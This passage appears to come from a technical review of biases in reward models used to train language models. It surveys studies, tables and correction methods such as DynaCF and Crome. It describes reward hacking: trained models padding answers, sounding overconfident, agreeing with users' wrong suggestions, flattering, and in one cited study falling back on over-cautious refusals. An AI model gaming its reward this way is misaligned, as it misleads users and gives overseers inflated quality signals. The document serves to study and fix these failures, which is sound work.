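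They also prove that, given the true reward and a list of the irrelevant features, evaluating the responses of language models trained with and without the correction is enough to tell the four results apart. The proof is short because the average changes in true reward and in those features define the four results. In practice, it is hard to get a trustworthy measure of true reward and to think of the right features to list.

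### From corrections to transfer

The theorem is about corrections to a reward model. Applying it to transfer benchmarks requires a further inference, but a fairly small one, because those benchmarks are also fixed test sets.

The same formulas give an example without any correction. The original score (length plus confidence plus correctness) ranks about 70% of random pairs from the test set correctly. With β = 1, training on this score raises average correctness by 1 if the three features are uncorrelated in the starting model's responses. If length and confidence each have a correlation of −0.6 with correctness in those responses, but are uncorrelated with each other, the same training lowers average correctness by 0.2.

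Suppose the test responses have the same mix of features in twenty languages. The reward model will be about 70% accurate in all twenty, but a developer can't tell from those results whether training will help or harm a particular language model. To predict that, the developer would have to know how the features correlate in that model's responses.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the same reward can behave differently on fixed and optimised responses. A 2024 study by Park and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that a DPO model's implicit reward correlated only weakly with response length on preference data like its training data, but substantially on responses the trained model wrote itself.

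### A length penalty that made answers worse

To test whether a bias can move, Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a widely used Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four language models at each setting. They then tested the models' factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and open questions from TriviaQA. For the TriviaQA questions, the models also had to state how confident they were.

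| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 204 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. But the language models trained with the largest penalty answered far fewer open questions correctly and were more confident in their answers. Their confidence also became less informative, with the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

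Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. The experiment supports the first part of this explanation better than the second. They did not measure whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers drove the change, nor whether the language models refused more questions. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy and may not have caused it. With four training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

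Other evidence suggests that optimization pressure need not increase confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same kind of penalty with a different reward model and three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was over-cautious refusals. In Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, did not change significantly, possibly because the original language model already gave in to users so often.

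### Corrections that target the wrong comparison

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

One correction for length bias, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve to the relation between score and length over all prompts and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, several reward models favoured shorter responses instead of longer ones.

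The two measures can disagree because prompts differ in how long an answer they need. A correction fitted to all prompts together may mostly remove differences between answers to different prompts, such as a request for an essay and a request for a date, but best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. On school mathematics problems, the corrected reward models instead favoured longer responses to the same prompt, and one picked correct solutions 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

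The other correction came from Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lamparth's. It finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short answers to the same question, and removes it. This weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and slightly improved the selected AlpacaEval responses for four of them. For the fifth, the selected responses beat those picked without the correction only 46.2% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues used this correction at its default strength for every reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could do if tuned for each one.

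In a review of 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, none reported enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained or selected responses but did not check a stated list of other features.

### Biases in leading reward models

Fein and colleagues looked for several biases in the same five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark of response pairs and larger sets, and the fifth was an older model. Besides the length biases described earlier, they found that all five penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt.

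Agreement with the user also had a large effect. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and one of the newer models had the second-highest rate, 58%. A language model trained against such a reward model could earn higher reward by repeating users' mistakes.

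The reward models were also sensitive to the correct answer's position in a list and to writing that resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation between score and resemblance was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and style.

Removing one direction from the reward model's internal activity reduced its biases related to length, doubt and position. This did not work for agreement with the user, because it weakened agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

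Averaged over the five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections, 70.1% after the correction for doubt, and 69.3% after the correction for length. Fein and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that their method does no harm. It also means that the benchmark score was almost the same whether or not a reward model had a strong bias against doubt.

They did not examine whether language models learn these biases during reinforcement learning. Whether a language model learns to exploit a bias depends on how often it already writes responses that the bias favours and how strongly developers optimise it. Another audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe found stranger biases in the Skywork reward model from their length experiment. The reward model gave extra points for triple spaces between words and for an invented quotation from a named official, while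 a separate language model used as a judge rated both unfavourably.

### Benchmark rank and training results

If accuracy on a fixed test were a good guide to safe optimisation, the most accurate reward models should also produce the best language models. Lamparth and colleagues collect several studies that tested this.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train separate language models against four reward models. The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, scored 79.8% but produced the language model with the lowest average score. The language model with the highest average came from a reward model with 73.6% accuracy. However, the language models' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each came from a single training run, and the runs with larger reward models used a weaker KL penalty. This single counterexample doesn't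 prove that the benchmark is useless.

A more systematic study by Wen and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, so accuracy was more useful for identifying much worse models than for choosing among good ones. The weaker correlation under reinforcement learning fits the idea that stronger optimisation reveals more of the flaws that a fixed test misses.

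The starting language model also matters. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) reports that a high benchmark score could fail to carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different base models. The theorem describes this kind of dependence, since the language model is not part of the benchmark. Fein and colleagues suggest that the bias toward familiar writing styles may explain some of it.

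Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce language models that differ considerably in usefulness. In a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting language model useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%.

### Testing on optimised responses

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a reward model before judging it. A developer who has corrected a bias should run best-of-n sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting language models from different families. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. An independent judge should measure correctness, because a judge with the same standards as the reward model may share its errors.

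They also advise developers to publish the spread of the scores before and after a correction, since halving the spread has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. If true reward falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one helps, the full version went too far, but if none does, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

The same procedure can test a claim about transfer. A developer who wants to use an English-trained reward model for Turkish could optimise a Turkish-writing language model against it and ask Turkish speakers to compare responses from before and after the optimisation. Wu and colleagues did something close to this for summaries and dialogue, but they did not systematically check which other features had changed.

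Such a test covers only the starting models, amount of optimisation and features that the developer chose. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel" of features.

### When transfer may be enough

Many uses of a reward model involve little optimisation, and good transfer may be enough for them. Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of response at most n times as common. If 1% of a language model's Turkish responses have a serious defect, picking the best of four drafts can raise that share to 4% at most, even if the reward model always scores defective responses highest. A developer who has measured how well the reward model ranks that language model's own Turkish drafts therefore has a good idea of what selection will do. A benchmark of translated responses from other models is weaker evidence, because those responses may have different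 defects.

The experiments on overoptimisation also support this reply. In Gao and colleagues' results, true quality rose before it fell. In Wu and colleagues' study, summaries also improved under fairly light optimisation. In the padding example, the lightest optimisation raised the true value from 0.40 to 0.54, although the reward model was badly wrong about padding.

A KL penalty can keep optimisation within this range, but it does not correct the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original language model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers want the language model to move away from its starting point when improvement is certain, but a uniform penalty discourages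 good changes along with bad ones.

Behaviour can also change a lot while the KL divergence stays small. Raising the share of responses with a particular defect from 1% to 50%, while changing nothing else, produces a divergence of only about 1.6, well below the summarization experiment's maximum of 4.4. The harmful length penalty in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues was used alongside a KL penalty.

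A language mismatch might offer some further protection, but only against exploitation of preferences tied to particular words, because a language model can pad its answers, sound certain or agree with the user in any language it writes. The evidence for even this limited protection is weak.

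## Tests that separate the intended property from its correlates

New data can expose a shortcut only if relying on the shortcut hurts the model's performance on that data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a correlate. According to an earlier workshop paper by three of them, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the correlate's relation to the label reverses in the new data or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

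A small calculation shows how far the lead on length must shift from its training value to tell two reward models apart. In a hypothetical set of English training pairs, the better response leads by an average of 1 on a noisy signal of correctness and by an average of 1 on length, and both features have noise with a standard deviation of 1. One reward model scores only the correctness signal. The other adds the signal and the length, which is the most accurate rule for these data. The table gives each model's ranking accuracy as the average lead on length changes.

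| Average lead on length | Correctness signal alone | Correctness signal plus length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (English training data) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Even after a substantial change in the data, with length's lead falling from 1 to 0.6, the model that uses length still does better. A developer who compared the two models on such data would pick the one with the shortcut. Length becomes a handicap only when its lead drops below 0.41 or, if the lead stays at 1, when its standard deviation exceeds 1.73.

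### Accuracy on the line

When researchers test many models, those that do better on ordinary data usually do better on new data too. On a graph, the models fall roughly along a rising line, so researchers call the pattern *accuracy on the line*. Many take it as a sign that shortcuts are rare in practice. They argue that if models gained accuracy by using shortcuts, the models most accurate on ordinary data should do badly on new data.

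Salaudeen and colleagues interpret the pattern differently. They prove that the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions, so a benchmark that still shows the line lacks the kind of shift that would make shortcuts harmful. They call such a benchmark *misspecified* as a test of robustness to shortcuts. In the row for a lead of 0.6, for example, the model with higher ordinary accuracy also has higher accuracy on the new data. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

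Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A program learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays, but many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. X-rays taken before treatment would show whether the program was relying on the tube, but X-rays from another hospital would not if its patients had tubes too.

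Reward models' English scores on the translated benchmark by Gureja and colleagues also closely predicted their scores in other languages. By the standard of Salaudeen and colleagues, this correlation makes the benchmark a poor test for shortcuts, although the benchmark still measures how much accuracy a model loses in Hebrew or Hindi.

A rising line is less conclusive if the models are too similar. If every reward model relied equally on length and differed only in ability, the more capable ones would do better on both ordinary data and a mild conflict test. Public reward models do have much in common. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, many of the best open ones were trained on the same collection of preference data.

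### Failures that an average hides

A data set that shows accuracy on the line as a whole may still contain many examples on which the relation runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They use this definition of the line:

|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data)| ≤ ε for every model

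Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger change on this scale than one from 50% to 51%. The value ε limits how far the models can be from the line. Accuracy on the new data rises with ordinary accuracy if a is positive and falls if a is negative.

Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records which new examples each model classifies correctly, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. They checked each subset on models not used in the search. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

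| Task | New examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

The correlation was 0.86 over all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images, which made up more than three quarters of the total. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have expected a more accurate model to do better on most of these patients. The sketches contained only a small subset of this kind, so the problem is less serious for some datasets than for others.

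Several checks suggest that the result is not just a product of searching so many possible subsets, which might turn up something odd in any data. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method had not simply collected hard cases. The inverse relation on the X-rays was weaker but still present when the models used for the check had entirely different architectures from those used for the search.

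Wrong labels could still explain part of the result, because a more accurate model disagrees with a wrong label more often. A few hundred sketches might have wrong labels, but labeling errors are unlikely to account for most of the effect on 55,000 X-rays.

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that noisy training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make ordinary and transfer accuracy negatively correlated, and that larger data sets may make this worse. Preference data are very noisy. For example, people often disagree about English summaries.

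OODSelect doesn't require anyone to name the correlate in advance, but it often can't identify the correlate afterwards. Medical records showed that the selected X-rays included more patients with certain conditions around the lungs, but when Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models what the selected photographs and sketches had in common, the models gave inconsistent answers. Training up to 4,200 models would also cost far more than most developers of reward models could afford.

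A developer who can name a correlate can split the test set by hand. The benchmark RM-Bench does this for style, as described earlier. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five reward models trained without the method it proposes.

| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Incorrect response has the richer style | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 78.0% | 54.9% | 67.3% |
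| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |

The first two columns of figures have a correlation of −0.84. The reward model with the lowest overall accuracy, which a developer ranking by averages would have put last, was the best of the five when style conflicted with correctness. Five models that differ in size and training data are too few to establish a general rule.

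### Changing one feature at a time

Conflict tests compare different responses, so a reward model may fail one for reasons other than the named correlate. A *counterfactual pair*, two versions of the same response that differ in one surface feature but have the same content, isolates the correlate better. The difference between their scores measures how much the model relies on that feature.

For example, a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The correct response says about 70 °C and presents this under a heading with bullet points. The incorrect response says 100 °C in plain prose. An edited version of the correct response has the same content without the formatting. A reward model might give these scores:

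| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 2.0 |
| Correct, plain | 0.4 |
| Incorrect, plain | 0.9 |

The *margin* is the score of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one. It is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 for the original pair and 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 after the edit. Liu and colleagues use two measures of the difference:

margin change = |original margin − edited margin| = |1.1 − (−0.5)| = 1.6

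preference flip = 1 if the edited margin is below zero, otherwise 0

Here the preference flips, so the reward model ranked the original pair correctly only because of the formatting. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted that pair as a success.

Margin changes are hard to compare between reward models with different scales, because doubling all the scores doubles the margin change without altering any ranking. Flips don't depend on the scale, but they miss any reliance too slight to reverse a ranking. They also include pairs that the model had ranked wrongly before the edit, since the definition uses only the edited margin.

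Margin change matters more than flips when a developer plans to optimise against the scores. If the formatted and plain versions were equally probable at first, training with β = 1 would make the formatted one e^1.6, or about five, times as probable as the plain one. This would happen even if no incorrect response scored close to either.

Liu and colleagues use these measures to change how a reward model learns. Their method, DynaCF, edits the preferred response in each training pair by fixed rules that simplify its formatting, wording or tone. It adds the average margin change to a penalty for flips to get a sensitivity s, then gives the pair the weight

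w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The Everest pair would get the minimum weight of 0.1, while a pair with a margin change of 0.2 and no flip would get 0.8. The reward model therefore learns less from pairs that it currently ranks by their presentation. DynaCF recalculates the weights during training because the shortcuts develop as the model learns. Weights fixed before training gave worse results than no weights.

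| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Incorrect response has the richer style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% |

With DynaCF, accuracy rose most on the pairs where style and correctness conflict, as it should if the method reduces reliance on style. Where the styles matched, it rose by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. But DynaCF only weakened the shortcut. The smaller model still did no better than chance on the conflicting pairs, and a gap of 41 points remained between the two columns.

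### Comparing the scores with human choices

A change in score does not prove that the model has made a mistake, because people may also like the edited feature, and for good reasons. For example, a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human choices on the same counterfactual pairs they gave the models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness). Three people judged each pair of responses. For each feature, the researchers measured how often a reward model preferred the exaggerated version (the *skew*) and how often its choice differed from the judges' majority choice (the *miscalibration*).

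Skew alone would have been misleading. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, which looks like a strong bias, but their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs. They scored the longer version higher just 60.1% of the time, yet their choices differed from people's more often for length than for lists. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, while random choices would have differed on about half. Across the five features, the average disagreement rate was 39.4%.

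Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested language models as judges and found that they chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. This matters for any test that uses a language model as the independent standard of quality, including many tests of optimised responses. If optimisation makes an assistant more flattering, such a judge may score the change as an improvement.

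The training data explain some of these preferences. When only one response in a training pair contained a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a weak tendency that became a strong preference in the trained models.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the worse response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

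The correction reduced disagreement between the models and people by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models chose responses with lists about as often as people did, and flattering responses less often. In the new training pairs, the response with the feature was always the worse one, so the models learned to penalise features that had needed no correction. RewardBench scores hardly changed, even though the models' preferences had changed a great deal.

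### When one edit changes several things

A counterfactual pair is weaker evidence when the edit changes more than the property being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate added length with the sentence "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, gives jogging and cycling as examples, and mentions cortisol levels, so it adds information and technical vocabulary as well as length. A reward model that scored it higher might be responding to any of the three.

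Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each text twice to correct for the changes a language model habitually makes when it rewrites. The model first adds a feature, then rewrites the result to remove it, and the test compares the two rewritten versions. Both include the model's habitual changes, so the effects of those changes largely cancel out. But if, for example, lengthening a text tends to add facts, shortening it again tends to remove them, and the two versions still differ in facts as well as length.

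DynaCF makes its edits with simple rules rather than free rewriting, and checks that details such as the numbers in a mathematical solution survive. This makes accidental changes less likely, but it also limits which features the method can edit, since no simple rule can turn a flattering answer into a neutral one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the correlate in place.

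Some features can't be varied while the content is held fixed. A vague answer, for example, by definition contains fewer specific claims than a precise one. For these features, the best a tester can do is ask people which version is better, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They used 300 participants per feature at a dollar per submission, so each of the four features cost about $300. Price is therefore not a major obstacle to testing a few named features.

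### Training on ties

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to make reward models ignore correlates without listing them. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then makes an answer better or worse in one of these qualities and trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

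Such an edit can also change other features, since a clearer answer may be longer. Crome therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about photosynthesis, one clear and long and the other muddled and short, are equally useless to someone asking about train times. Crome labels this pair a tie, so training pushes the model's predicted preference toward 50% and the two scores closer together. Any feature that raised the clearer answer's score, other than its relevance to the original question, should then lose influence. Crome does the same with the original training pairs, which cover correlates unrelated to the edits.

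Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also improved best-of-n results across a range of n on general requests, safety and school mathematics. The best-of-n results are better evidence than the benchmark score, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates.

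A reward model could satisfy all the tie labels and still reward length. Both answers in a tie pair are off-topic, and a reward model can often detect that, so it could learn to ignore length when neither answer is relevant and keep rewarding it when both are. This rule resembles the predictors in the invariance theorems that behave well only on familiar data. The gains in best-of-n sampling suggest that Crome does more than teach this rule, but they don't show how much the model still relies on length when the answers are relevant.

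### Does invariance training strengthen later evidence?

If a developer trains a reward model to ignore length, a pass on a Spanish test may become stronger evidence that the model scores the intended property. Bayes' theorem shows when it does. Suppose three hypotheses are equally likely: the model scores the intended property, it relies on length, or it relies on a correlate that nobody has thought of. As in the earlier example, the model passes the Spanish test with probability 0.9 if it scores the property and 0.8 if it relies on either correlate. Without the training to ignore length, a pass raises the probability that the model scores the intended property from 0.33 to 0.36.

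Now suppose that the training lowers the probability of a length shortcut to 0.05. What happens to the remaining probability makes all the difference.

| Effect of the training | Intended property before the Spanish test | Intended property after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance training | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| The other two hypotheses gain equally | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| The model switches from length to the unnamed correlate | 0.33 | 0.36 |

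In the middle row, the training gives the developer good reason to be more confident. The Spanish test adds as little as before, because a model would be almost equally likely to pass whether it tracked the intended property or the unnamed correlate. In the last row, the training has achieved nothing, and no test for length could reveal this, because the model would pass every such test while relying on something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this switch reward bias substitution.

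Training on one kind of pair also weakens later tests that use the same kind. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs with added jargon may do well on further such pairs because it learned that jargon is irrelevant, or merely because it learned to recognise the style in which a particular language model inserts jargon. The training and test pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues both came from GPT-4o, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

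A developer could get around this by leaving one correlate out of the training pairs. If training against length and formatting also reduces reliance on jargon, which the pairs never varied, the model has probably moved closer to judging content. If reliance on jargon stays the same or grows, the model has probably learned a list of exceptions. Crome comes closest to this design, since its training pairs don't target particular correlates. Its results would be more convincing if they included the change in score for each of several features, because overall accuracy could improve even as reliance on one of them grew.

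### Correlates nobody has named

Conflict tests and counterfactual pairs require someone to think of the correlate first, and a correlate can go unnoticed for years. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been a standard image recognition benchmark for over a decade when *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reported that models trained on it used watermarks as a sign that a picture showed a carton. Adding a transparent watermark to the test pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7% on average. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used model, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

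Those models had passed years of tests on new photographs. None of the tests added watermarks, so a model could rely on watermarks without lowering its score. Reward models may well have similar shortcuts. The audit described earlier found that one reward model preferred triple spaces, which most people would not have thought to test.

Optimisation against the reward model is the only common test that doesn't require someone to list the suspected correlates first. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select for whatever raises the score, even if nobody has thought to test for it. A person still has to notice that quality has fallen, but recognising a bad answer is easier than predicting what will make it bad. However, optimisation finds only errors that appear in what the language model writes. If the model never writes triple spaces, selecting among its drafts won't reveal that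 the reward model scores them highly.

### What each test can exclude

The table compares the tests by which rival explanations a good result can rule out. Most of the probing shifts from Clymer and colleagues belong with the conflict tests.

| Test | What a good result can exclude | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shift, such as a new language or subject | Shortcuts tied to the original data, such as stock English phrases | Low if a translation or suitable data set exists | Correlates that still accompany the better response, and most mixtures |
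| Conflict test | Heavy reliance on a named correlate | Moderate, because someone must build the pairs and verify which response is better | Unnamed correlates, and reliance too slight to reverse the rankings tested |
| Counterfactual pairs | Even slight reliance on a named feature, for responses like those edited | Moderate, because the edits need checking and some features need human judgements | Unnamed features, and side effects of the edit |
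| Optimisation against the reward model | Serious exploitable errors within reach of the language model and amount of optimisation used | High, because it needs many drafts or training runs and an independent measure of quality | Errors that another language model or stronger optimisation would reach, and errors that the independent judge shares |

The effort each test takes suggests an order for running them. A developer can start by applying simple rules, such as "choose the longer response", to the transfer data. This takes almost no effort and shows whether the transfer test could have exposed a reward model that relied on those shortcuts. Counterfactual pairs can then measure reliance on the features that the transfer test could not rule out. Optimising against the reward model makes most sense once it has passed the first two tests, since a model that fails them will probably fail under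 optimisation too.

Combining the tests can reveal things that no single test would. For example, a reward model trained on English counterfactual pairs may have learned to ignore padding only in English. Testing it on Turkish translations of those pairs would show whether it also ignores padding in Turkish, whereas an ordinary Turkish benchmark would not. After optimisation, a developer can also remove a feature that has become more common in the language model's responses, such as repeated assurances of confidence, and score the responses again. If the scores fall most of the way back to their level before optimisation, and human judges see no loss of quality, that feature accounts for most of the apparent improvement.
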